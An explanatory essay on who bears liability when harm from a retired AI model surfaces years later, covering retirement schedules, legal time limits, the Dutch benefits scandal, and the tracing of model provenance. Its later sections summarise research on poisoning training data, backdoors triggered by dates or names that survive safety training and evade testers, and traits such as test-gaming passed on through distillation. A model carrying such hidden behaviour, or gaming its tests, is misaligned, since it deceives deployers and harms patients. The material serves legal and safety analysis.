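# Who answers for harm found years after an AI model is retired

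## How AI models are retired and why claims can come later

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models regularly retire them, which means withdrawing old models and offering newer ones instead. They typically retire a model that runs on their own servers less than a year and a half after its release. Some harms take far longer to show. A slightly high dose can damage an organ over many years, and a fault that somebody hid in a model can go unnoticed until an investigator finds it. Anyone seeking compensation then has to work out which model caused the harm, whether the law still allows a claim, whether anyone is left to pay, and how to prove a fault in software that may no longer run anywhere.

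### Models, versions and names

A model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The provider is the company that develops a model and offers it to others. A deployer is an organisation, such as a clinic, that uses the model in its own product or work. Providers release models in series, and each fixed release, with its own weights and release date, is a model version. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats every version as a separate asset because a system trained in 2024 answers a query today just as it did on its release day. When a provider releases a successor under the same family name, the older version usually stays on sale for a while under a dated identifier.

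The product name is a poorer guide. Google Cloud offers aliases, names that point to the newest stable version, so a customer can get different weights without changing any code. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of bias in how language models judge business pitches, found that one model's pattern of results changed within a year although its name stayed the same. Sometimes no dated name exists. OpenAI offered developers the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest", and withdrew it in February 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found no dated release that corresponds to that later version. A patient who remembers using "GPT-4o" has therefore named a family of versions, and the evidence needed for a claim may concern only one of them.

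### Hosted and open-weight models

The practical effect of retiring a model depends on who holds its weights. A hosted model runs on the computers of its provider or a cloud company. Customers never have a copy and reach it over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, notes that a developer can keep an ordinary software library at an old version indefinitely, whereas requests to a hosted model fail once it shuts down.

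Kim also matched thousands of code changes on GitHub to the retirement dates of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to see how deployers respond. An estimated 82% of the moves away from a retired model came after the shutdown date. Not all of these were emergencies, since some applications were idle and some developers were only tidying up. In 93% of the changes whose files Kim examined, developers just replaced the old model's name with a new one. A deployer's current software will therefore often contain the successor's name, and only older records will show which model was there before.

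Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its maker can stop supporting it but cannot withdraw every copy. A deployer who saved the files can keep running them for as long as suitable hardware exists. For this reason, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) gave such models no retirement date when they traced the models behind 5,242 medical papers in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*. Hosted commercial models made up 77.7% of the 8,931 mentions in the papers' abstracts, compared with 12.2% for open-weight models. Of all mentions, 42% concerned a model that had retired by publication or was due to retire within two years of it. These figures describe what medical researchers study, which may differ from what clinics use, but they suggest that much of the published evidence about how models performed in medicine will come to rest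 on tests that nobody can repeat.

### Retirement is not deletion

Retiring a model version ends access to it through a given service. A provider can do this without deleting the model, which would mean destroying every copy of the weights that the provider holds. The published definitions cover only access. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a "deprecated" model still works but has a retirement date, and requests to a "retired" model fail. OpenAI uses "shutdown" to mean that a model no longer accepts requests through its standard API, but adds that some developers may be able to keep using the model by paying for dedicated capacity. Google Cloud describes its retired versions as "permanently deactivated", which doesn't specify what happens to the weights.

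A model can remain available after it is retired. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that paying users of its chat service could still talk to the model and that developers could apply for API access. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, though it has committed to keeping the weights of all models it releases publicly.

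Retirement dates also differ from one service to the next. GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, which Wu counts as 641 days after release, while OpenAI's schedule keeps two dated versions of it available to developers until 14 January 2027. Ku and Siddiqui (2026) point out in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* that Google's cloud went on offering Claude Sonnet 3.7 after Anthropic's own services dropped it on 19 February 2026. They conclude that a later investigator needs to know the service and the date, as well as the version name, to tell whether a model was available. No retirement schedule shows whether a model's weights still exist.

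### How long a version stays in service

Providers retire models mainly because of the cost of keeping them running. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) states that the cost and complexity of serving models are roughly proportional to their number. Meanwhile, the income from a model falls quickly. Zhang and colleagues followed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most large developers, and found that a leading version's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period. The median version has earned 88% of its total revenue there by the time its developer issues a final retirement notice. OpenRouter's customers switch easily, and Zhang and colleagues expect large organisations with carefully tested installations to move more slowly. A hospital could well be among the last users of a version that its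 provider has little commercial reason to keep.

Siddiqui's *The Retiring Witness*, a census of 22 retirements at three providers, gives the most direct count of model lifetimes. Ku and Siddiqui recomputed it from the stored data. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months. The mean was higher, at 18.72 months, because a few versions lasted much longer than the rest. Lifetimes ranged from 3.9 to 40.3 months, and 17 of the 22 versions lasted less than 24 months.

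The recomputation confirms the arithmetic, but 22 retirements are a small sample, and Ku and Siddiqui do not present them as a complete list. The release dates come from the original census and may not be the day a particular service first offered the model to customers. The data also include a planned retirement date for Google's Gemini 2.5 models, 16 October 2026, which Google later moved by four days. A list of retirements also leaves out every model still in service, which biases the result towards short lives.

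Zhang and colleagues checked that last point using 141 dated versions from four developers. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard technique from medical survival studies that counts a version still in service as having lasted at least until now. Their median was 16 months, almost the same as the census, with medians of 18 months for OpenAI, 16 for Anthropic, 11 for the French company Mistral and 10 for Google. Recent retirements fit the pattern. For example, the 29 September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired fourteen months later, on 30 November 2026. A median of about sixteen months therefore looks sound for hosted models from the large developers, but it is little guide to small providers of specialised medical systems, which neither count set out to cover.

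Customers cannot rely on much warning either. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns call for something faster. Anthropic's is to give at least 60 days. These are published policies, and *Auditing a Moving Target* found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or a notice period in the provider documents it examined.

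### Two kinds of time limit

Most legal systems also limit how long an injured person has to sue, in two ways that are easy to confuse.

A limitation period usually starts when the claimant knows, or should know, of the harm and its source. Suppose the period is three years. A tenant lives until 2030 in a flat with a faulty heater, and in 2036 a doctor tells her that its fumes caused her nerve damage. If she had no earlier reason to suspect the heater, she can sue until 2039.

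An expiry period is an outer limit on when a claim can be brought, and it runs whether or not the claimant knows of the harm. Lawyers in the United States call it a statute of repose, and elsewhere it is often called a longstop. *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2014, involved such a limit. CTS, an electronics manufacturer, had stored chemicals on a site in North Carolina and then sold the site. Landowners sued over polluted well water nearly 24 years after the sale (Barclay 2015). The landowners said they had learned of the pollution only in 2009, according to the opinion reproduced in vLex's *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger*. North Carolina barred suits brought more than ten years after a defendant's last wrongful act. Counted from the sale, that limit had passed in about 1997, some twelve years before the landowners said they learned of the pollution.

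A federal law on polluted sites helped people in the landowners' position by starting limitation periods when the injury was discovered. The court ruled by seven votes to two that the law did not change state expiry periods, according to the ABA Journal's *Superfund law doesn't pre-empt state outer limit for filing tort suit*. It reasoned partly from the purpose of each limit. Justia's case summary, *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), explains that a limitation period encourages claimants to pursue their claims diligently, while an expiry period reflects a legislature's decision that a defendant should be free of the matter after a certain time. On that view, the landowners' ignorance did not affect the expiry period, however reasonable it was.

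The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers software and uses both limits. It has a three-year limitation period that depends on the injured person's knowledge, and a ten-year expiry period. The expiry period normally runs from the day the product goes on the market, and is longer where the symptoms of an injury are slow to emerge, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

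### Four clocks

A late claim depends on four stretches of time, and nobody has set them to match.

| Clock | When it starts | When it stops | What sets its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of the harm | The model gives bad advice or acts wrongly | Somebody notices the harm and connects it to the model | The course of an illness, or how well a fault was hidden |
| Legal time limit | The claimant's knowledge, or the product's release | The right to sue ends | Legislation |
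| Life of the records | Somebody creates a log, a document or a copy of the weights | The last copy disappears or becomes unreadable | Record-keeping laws and company policy |
| Life of the provider | The company's founding | Insolvency or dissolution | The company's business |

Retiring a model does not stop any of these time limits from running, although outsiders often can no longer test the model after that date. Ku and Siddiqui point out that the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, but does not require them to keep the model itself in working order. An investigator might therefore have a full technical file but no working model to test.

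Anthropic has committed to preserving model weights for at least the lifetime of the company. If a provider with a commitment like this became insolvent, a claimant could lose the defendant and the best evidence in the same year. Even a complete archive is of little use once the claimant's right to sue has expired, and a claimant who sues in time may still lose for lack of evidence.

### An example: the medical advice system

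An invented case shows how these time periods fit together. A provider places a medical advice system on the EU market on 1 September 2028 and retires it on 1 January 2030, after sixteen months, an ordinary lifespan for a hosted model.

In 2029, while the system is still in service, a clinic trains its own model on the system's outputs. This technique is called distillation, and the clinic's model is a downstream model, meaning one made from another. When the provider retires the original system, the clinic's model retains what it learned from that system and can stay in use.

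Three losses come to light in 2041, more than twelve years after the system went on the market:

- A patient has organ damage that developed slowly as a result of dosing advice.
- Another patient suffered an injury in 2029 and felt it at once, but only now does its cause turn out to be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.
- The clinic has lost income.

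The patient with organ damage had no symptoms for years. The patient injured in 2029 knew about the injury all along but had no way to know its cause. The clinic's loss is purely financial, and the clinic is also a deployer that built its own model.

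## How harm from an AI model can stay hidden for years

In the invented case, nobody discovers the losses until more than a decade after the medical advice system went on sale. Harm can stay hidden that long in at least three ways. Wrong advice can pass into records and working habits that outlast the model. Poisoned training data can affect later models as well as the first one trained on it. A backdoor can survive further training and do nothing until someone happens to use its trigger.

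The evidence for these hidden harms is uneven. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry documented serious harm to families from the working practices around a system that a public authority used. The studies of poisoning and backdoors described here were laboratory experiments in which researchers planted the fault themselves and knew what to look for.

### Wrong decisions that outlast the system

Suppose the advice system recommends too high a dose in 2029. A doctor enters the dose in the patient's file, a colleague renews the prescription, and the clinic copies the figure into its own dosing table. The provider then retires the system, but the patient keeps taking the drug. The file may not show that the dose came from a model.

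*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses its title to mean whatever a withdrawn system leaves behind in an institution. It divides this debris into six types, each with a question that an auditor could, in principle, answer from evidence.

| Type of debris | What remains | Question that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Wrong or biased entries in records | Do current records still contain classifications that the system produced? |
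| Procedural | Routines built around the system | Does the workflow still assume that the system's outputs exist? |
| Capability | Lost skill and judgement | Could staff do the original task competently today without the system? |
| Equity | Harm to identifiable people, without a remedy | Do particular people still bear harm from the system's past decisions? |
| Accountability | Repairs that nobody owns | Can the institution name who is responsible for putting things right? |
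| Legitimacy | General distrust | Do outsiders distrust the institution even if the system never affected them? |

Data, procedural and capability debris can all keep causing harm after the model is retired. Frimpong gives the example of a biased risk-scoring system whose classifications stay in client records and influence later decisions. If the organisation trains its next model on those records, the error enters a system that has no formal connection with the old one. Lost skill makes the harm harder to discover, because the staff best placed to notice a wrong dose or refusal have stopped making those judgements themselves. Frimpong relies here on older research, which found that automation can erode operators' skills and that people often trust a machine's output even when it is wrong.

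Organisations also have a motive not to look for harm. Frimpong proposes a withdrawal protocol under which an organisation would review past incidents and name an officer responsible for any remaining risk, but concedes that few would volunteer to record the best evidence against themselves. Regulators or large customers would therefore need to insist on the protocol, and candid reports would need some legal protection. Without that pressure, the first sign of trouble will probably be complaints from outside the organisation about what seem to be unrelated human mistakes, until somebody collects enough of them to see a pattern.

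Proof that errors persist in this way is hard to find. One of Frimpong's two cases is an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. It scored applicants from one to five stars using patterns from ten years of hiring decisions, most of which had favoured men, and it learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the project, although a reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018. Nobody independent audited the tool, and Amazon has published no review of what happened afterwards. Frimpong therefore treats any lasting influence on Amazon's recruiters as an inference from how such systems work, not a documented effect, so the case illustrates the theory but isn't evidence for it.

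### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Frimpong's other case is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possibly fraudulent, and dual nationality was one of its risk factors. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and families fell into debt and bankruptcy. Youth-protection services took children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. Frimpong, citing Amnesty International, describes these removals as a secondary result of the financial and administrative damage. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

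The families knew about the harm straight away because they received demands for money they did not owe. But a family could not tell from its own demand that an algorithm had selected its file, let alone that nationality had counted against it. Finding this out required comparing many files or getting access to the authority's systems.

The state has taken longer to work out what it owes than it spent using the algorithm. Parents could apply for redress until the end of 2023, and about 69,500 did, according to a progress report in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. The redress agency had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025, according to a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Parents it recognised as victims received at least €30,000 and on average €40,400. According to official answers to questions from the Eerste Kamer (2026),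 the Dutch senate, about 60% of them received the minimum, and the total was just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. Dividing that total by the average gives roughly 42,000 recognised parents.

Parents can also claim for damage these payments do not cover, such as lost income or medical costs. By 1 June 2026 more than 20,000 had done so, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of redress. Palmen expected the number to reach about 26,000, which coincidentally matches the inquiry's count of wrongly accused families. Under the original procedure, these claims would have taken another ten to twenty years, so the government moved parents to two faster routes, aiming to compensate everyone by the end of 2027.

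The government now looks unlikely to meet that target. Four out of five parents chose the slower of the two routes, run by a private foundation that was closing about 300 claims a month in September and needed to close at least 675 (Dagblad010, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026). By mid-October the government was expected to miss its deadline, at a cost of some €200 million for each year of delay (Dagblad010, *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026). That month the government sent parliament a bill to clarify the scheme's steps and time limits (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026). EenVandaag reported in September that a promised review of the files on all the children taken into care is not going ahead for now (*Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*, 2026). Thousands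 of people still have open claims seven years after the tax authority stopped using the algorithm.

This is strong evidence of what Frimpong calls equity debris, and the cabinet's fall is reasonable evidence of lost legitimacy. The case for accountability debris is weaker. Frimpong's test is whether the institution can name who is responsible for putting things right, and the Dutch state can, because it has a state secretary and an agency for the purpose. Frimpong relies on government reports from 2021, when fewer than half of the recognised victims had been paid, but the delays suggest a scheme with far more claims than it can handle. Frimpong also offers no Dutch evidence that the algorithm's classifications remained in later records or routines. There is therefore good evidence that injuries persist, but little that a wrong output keeps causing new ones through records and habits, though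 this is plausible.

It is also hard to say how much of the damage the algorithm caused. One ground for redress is that officials treated a parent with prejudice. Palmen's letter lists the five criteria for this, which include stopping the benefit without an individual assessment and refusing it over the slightest irregularity. All five concern what officials did with a file, regardless of whether an algorithm selected it. The €1.7 billion therefore measures harm from a whole system of enforcement. These figures would be little help to a claimant who had to prove that the software was at fault rather than the people who acted on its output.

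Poor records have also made it hard to establish who was wronged. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments. Palmen, the state secretary, called the report incorrect and incomplete because the tax authority's postal records show only that it sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. Finding out would mean assessing every parent again, which Palmen has ruled out. The redress scheme makes up for the missing records by giving most weight to the parent's own account. A court hearing an ordinary claim for compensation may not give that account as much weight, and even within the scheme, parents who want an individual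 calculation of their losses must show that a link with the benefits affair is plausible.

### Poisoned data and the models built from it

Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that a model learns harmful behaviour. It leaves far fewer records than the Dutch algorithm, which did its damage through decisions that people could look up. Developers take much of their training data from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. An attacker can use data poisoning to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that normal use will not reveal.

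Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, large models are hard to poison, because even a tiny percentage of their training text is more than an attacker could realistically plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this assumption on 72 language models trained from scratch. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They tried to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise behave normally, a mild fault that is easy to measure.

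Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Whether the attack worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned a later stage of training. They gave an existing model with 8 billion weights further training in refusing harmful requests, and included examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests of ability as an unpoisoned model. A deployer who ran those tests before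 buying the model would have seen no sign of the poisoning.

The experiments fall well short of a real attack on a commercial product, and Souly and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated an attack that works from start to finish. A model with thirteen billion weights is small compared with the leading models, and writing gibberish is a much simpler fault than recommending a wrong dose to a particular kind of patient. The researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour would take more poisoned data. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in the main stage of training would survive the safety training that companies carry out before release.

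If a poisoned model reached the market, the fault could spread to models that others make from it. A model made by further training starts from the original's weights, so it can inherit the fault directly. Distillation passes on only the original's outputs, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025, in experiments on what they called subliminal learning, that someone who reads those outputs carefully can't always spot what is harmful in them.

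*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told a "teacher" model to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it produced something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes acquired the obsession. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 family, and also showed it in an open-weight model with 7 billion weights. Other researchers later found it in a model with 4 billion.

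According to Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in *Homeopathic Learning*, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can spread this way only if the teacher and student start from the same underlying model. Whether the effect also depends on the training method is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, as its title indicates, attributes it to LoRA, a form of further training that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues retrained all of the students' weights and a trait still passed to them, but in most of those runs it disappeared as training went on. This suggests that LoRA isn't strictly necessary, though the effect seems much more fragile without it.

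In the invented case, the clinic's model could have picked up hidden traits from the outputs if it started from the same underlying model as the provider's. It probably did not if it started from an unrelated one, which is one reason tests of a model's ancestry matter to a claimant. Wrong doses stated plainly in the outputs would have been passed on in either case.

Subliminal learning can transfer traits more harmful than a fondness for cats. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and others in which it transferred backdoors and a tendency to hack in tasks where the model acted on its own.

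### Why checking the training data may not be enough

A careful company might test a batch of training data by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. Clarke and colleagues found that such a test can miss poisoned data. In their experiments, poisoned data that had little or no effect alone created a backdoor when mixed with similar clean data.

In the simplest case, the researchers told a teacher model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. Each request for these lists mentioned the same name, which served as the trigger. A student model trained on the lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists from the same teacher without the German instruction, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the name appeared, and never otherwise. The training data contained no German words.

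They then repeated the experiment with other kinds of data. One version used obsolete bird names, which can lead a model to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Another used examples of a model gaming a test. It measured misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The last used a small program that recognises handwritten digits.

| Behaviour measured | Poisoned data only, trigger present | Poisoned and clean data, trigger present | Poisoned and clean data, trigger absent |
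|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Nineteenth-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | Low |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

Clarke and colleagues hypothesize that the clean data works by providing a contrast. In the poisoned examples, the trigger and the task always occur together, so the data does not show which of them goes with the trait. Training then tends to link the trait to the task, and the trait does not show up in ordinary conversation. Adding clean examples of the same task, without the trigger or the trait, leaves only the trigger to explain the difference. A simple statistical model reproduces the general shape of the results but does not account for everything. In some settings, for instance, enough poisoned data produced the trait without any clean data.

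Adding data means more training steps, so the researchers also checked whether longer training could explain the German result. It could not, because a student trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still gave no German answers. The effect also disappeared when they removed the name from the examples.

The rise in misaligned answers is the smallest, but it is the most relevant to safety. As a safety measure, developers openly ask for a bad behaviour during training, hoping the model will then show it only on request. Here, that instruction itself came to trigger misaligned answers to questions unrelated to the training task.

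These results come from two small open-weight models and one image classifier, using poisoned data that the researchers made for the purpose. They have not tested the main stage of training or full retraining of larger models. Still, if someone investigates a harm years later, one supplier could truthfully show that its data did nothing when tested alone, and another could show that its data was clean, even though the combination had created the fault. An investigator would need to know everything that went into the mixture to reproduce the fault, because a sample of the suspicious data would not be enough.

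Hidden harm can also arise without anyone intending it. Clarke and colleagues suggest this could happen if a company distils several specialised models into one, and one of the specialists has an unwanted trait. That specialist's subject could then act as the trigger, with the other models' outputs as the clean data. The combined model might misbehave only on questions about kidney medicine, for example, and pass any evaluation that left out that subject. This is a conjecture from the laboratory results, and the paper reports no such case in a real product.

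### Backdoors that survive further training

After its main training, a model usually goes through several more rounds of training before it reaches its users. The provider trains it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and a deployer may then adapt it to its own work. This later training may not remove a fault that was planted earlier.

Hubinger and colleagues tested that hope in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training a model on examples chosen to provoke its bad behaviour could even make matters worse by teaching it to recognise its trigger more precisely. The use of a date as the trigger matters for slow harms because a model with this kind of fault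 could behave perfectly in every test before its release if the date had not yet arrived.

That study is now nearly three years old, and later work has not settled how general the result is. Souly and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team did not plant its backdoors during the main stage of training, when poisoned web pages would take effect. They also cite a 2024 study by Zhang and others, which suggests that backdoors planted at that stage to make a model produce gibberish survive later training, but which tested only models of up to 7 billion weights. Overall, they describe the evidence on persistence as inconclusive.

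The researchers tested this themselves on a model with 6.9 billion weights and a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Right after the poisoning, the trigger worked almost every time. It worked less often as they continued training on clean data alone, and the speed of the decline varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not try to explain the variation because they had only three such comparisons.

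This fading complicates the search for evidence. Suppose the provider has deleted the original medical advice system, and an investigator can examine only the clinic's downstream model. Finding the backdoor there would be informative, but not finding it would prove little. The clinic's later training could have weakened a fault that was fully active when the original system injured the patient, or the backdoor may never have passed to the clinic's model.

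### Looking for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

The success rates in these studies measure how well a backdoor works for somebody who knows the trigger, not how often an outside investigator would find it. Some of the same experiments also give some idea of what a tester who doesn't know the trigger would see.

Without the trigger, a tester would usually see nothing wrong. In the German experiment, the student never answered in German when the trigger was absent, even if the prompt contained a different name. The digit classifier misread 60.5% of images with the trigger but at most 0.3% of those without it. In the misalignment experiment, the model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time under an ordinary prompt, about the same rate as before any of the training. Testing more thoroughly under the same ordinary conditions would not help much, because there is hardly any difference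 to detect.

Testers who don't know the trigger can sometimes find signs of it by guessing. When Clarke and colleagues tried an instruction that resembled the trigger in the misalignment experiment, the model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% before training and 15.7% with the exact trigger. A tester who got that close might have noticed something odd. But when Souly and colleagues tried triggers that looked similar to the real one, their models behaved normally in the great majority of cases, so a tester could come very close to the trigger and get no hint of it.

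Clarke and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gisler and others showing that content filters applied before training do not reliably catch traits passed on through innocuous-looking outputs. This is unsurprising, since the number lists contained nothing objectionable to filter. They suggest removing any features that reveal which source a piece of data came from before mixing it with the rest, but have not tested whether that works. Souly and colleagues also leave better data filtering, and methods for finding backdoors in finished models, to future research. How hard a backdoor was to find may matter in court too, since some product liability laws excuse a producer for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time.

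Retirement makes the search even harder, because looking for an unknown trigger means running the model repeatedly with different inputs and comparing the results. An investigator who has only saved conversations can look for a feature that the harmful ones share, but the trigger may appear in very few of the saved conversations.

A doctor treating the patient injured in 2029 would have seen one wrong dose from a system that was usually right, and would probably have recorded it as an isolated error. The same error might have happened to a handful of people in other hospitals whose cases also contained the trigger, without anyone comparing the cases. In 2041 the explanation might come from a researcher who finds the poisoned documents in an old collection of web pages, or from a former employee who knew about them.

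## Tracing a harm to a model version and its descendants

Once somebody suspects that a model caused an injury, an investigator has to identify which version gave the answer. If that version was built from another model, the investigator has to identify that model too. The two steps rely on different evidence, much of which exists only if somebody saved it while the model was in service.

### Finding the version that gave the answer

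The best evidence is a log of the original request. A useful entry contains the question, answer, time, service that ran the model and exact model identifier that the deployer's software requested. Many deployers will have no such log. Google Cloud's *Anthropic's Claude models*, a documentation page from 2025, describes 30-day request logging as an option that customers have to switch on.

An investigator can next check the deployer's old source code. Software teams usually keep a dated history of their changes, which can show the identifier in use on a given day. Some identifiers are enough to establish the version, such as Anthropic's "claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219", which ends in a date. Anthropic also lists "claude-haiku-5-5", which has no date, so an investigator would have to check the documentation from that time to learn whether the name meant one fixed release. An alias always requires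 this extra check, and only the provider is likely to have a record of which release it referred to on a particular day.

Dates can rule versions out, but only for a known hosting service, because each service sets its own.

| Model | End date at Anthropic | End date announced for another service |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2026 | Amazon Bedrock, 28 April 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 19 February 2026 | Amazon Bedrock, 19 June 2026 |
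| Claude Haiku 3 | 20 April 2026 | Google Cloud, 23 August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | GitHub Copilot, 17 February 2026 |

The dates for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, come from *End of Support for Google Gemini 2.0 Flash* and *End of Support for Google Gemini 2.5 Pro*, two customer notices by Soracom, whose product relied on Bedrock. The Google date is from Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations*. Google also kept Haiku 3.5 for longer than Anthropic did, according to Ku and Siddiqui.

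An answer from March 2026 could therefore have come from Sonnet 3.7 through Bedrock, even though Anthropic's own schedule lists the model as retired by then. It is also possible to blame a model that a service had already dropped. GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop Opus 4.1 more than five months before Anthropic did, so an answer from Copilot in May probably came from another model. A date alone will rarely identify the version, because several are usually on sale at once.

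### Comparing a suspect model's answers with a possible parent's

Suppose the investigator finds that the answer came from a model the deployer had adapted. Most adaptation is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of data. It usually leaves much of a model's behaviour as it was, so parent and descendant often give the same answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test that works without access to either model's weights:

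1. The tester draws a few thousand short random prompts and avoids any with an obvious continuation, since agreement on those means little.
2. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect model, the candidate parent and a group of control models. The controls do similar work to the candidate but are not ancestors of the suspect.
3. For each prompt, the tester looks only at the first token, a word or piece of a word, that each model produces. The similarity between two models is the number of matching tokens divided by the number of prompts.
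4. A standard test for comparing proportions, the z-test, checks whether the suspect agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with each control.
5. The tester reports descent only if the candidate beats every control.

In an invented case with 3,000 prompts, the suspect matches the candidate on 1,500 and the closest control on 1,200. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance. If the suspect matched the control on 1,480, the difference could easily be luck, and the test would not indicate descent.

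Each additional control adds another chance of a false alarm, so Nikolić and colleagues tighten the threshold with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits the overall risk of a false alarm from chance to 5%. With ten controls, the strongest result must have at most a 0.5% probability of arising by chance, the next at most 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the weakest.

They tried the test on two collections of popular models from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. One had 100 derived models with 1 to 4 billion weights, and the other had 383 smaller ones. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parents the test named were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true relationships. Almost every positive result was correct when the tester was checking for one particular parent, which is closer to the position of a claimant who suspects a particular provider.

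The 5% figure covers only the chance involved in choosing prompts. It is not the probability that an accused provider is innocent, because unrelated models can also agree for other reasons. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of two medical diagnosis models that answer alike because they do the same job. If the controls were all general-purpose models, an unrelated medical model could look like a parent. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct results fell to 55% in the collection of larger models and below 10% in the more varied one. Using more prompts slightly increased the number of wrong accusations, because the test began to pick up weaker resemblances. An investigator in 2041 would need medical models from around 2029 as controls, and many of those may have disappeared too.

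Shared training data can also make one model look like a descendant of another. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that 32 open-weight models ranked as most likely to come next after 250 fixed knowledge prompts. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of models with no known relationship averaged 0.22, and fine-tuned models and their documented parents averaged 0.39. Models trained separately on identical data averaged 0.48, higher than parent and child. That gap nearly closed after a correction for shared vocabulary, and each of the two higher averages rests on only three pairs, but the result is still a reason not to treat similarity as proof of descent.

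The same experiments show that the exact parent is hard to identify. Wu and colleagues looked for the parents of five models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models further. The true parent was among the top two candidates every time but ranked first only once. In the other four cases, a close relative ranked first, such as a version of the same parent trained to follow instructions. That may not be precise enough for a claimant who has to name a version.

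The test by Nikolić and colleagues also assumes that nobody has tried to hide the relationship. Heavy fine-tuning can weaken the resemblance until the test misses it, and a company that expects an investigation could alter its model's answers on purpose.

### Comparing the weights themselves

If investigators can get the suspect model's weights, comparing them with the retired model's is a stronger method. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, while two models trained separately from scratch have unrelated weights even if they have the same structure. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that uses this difference without reading whole models. The tool samples weights from fixed positions in each layer and saves them, with some summary statistics, as a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes. The positions are the same for any two models of the same shape, so the tool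 can compare their samples number by number.

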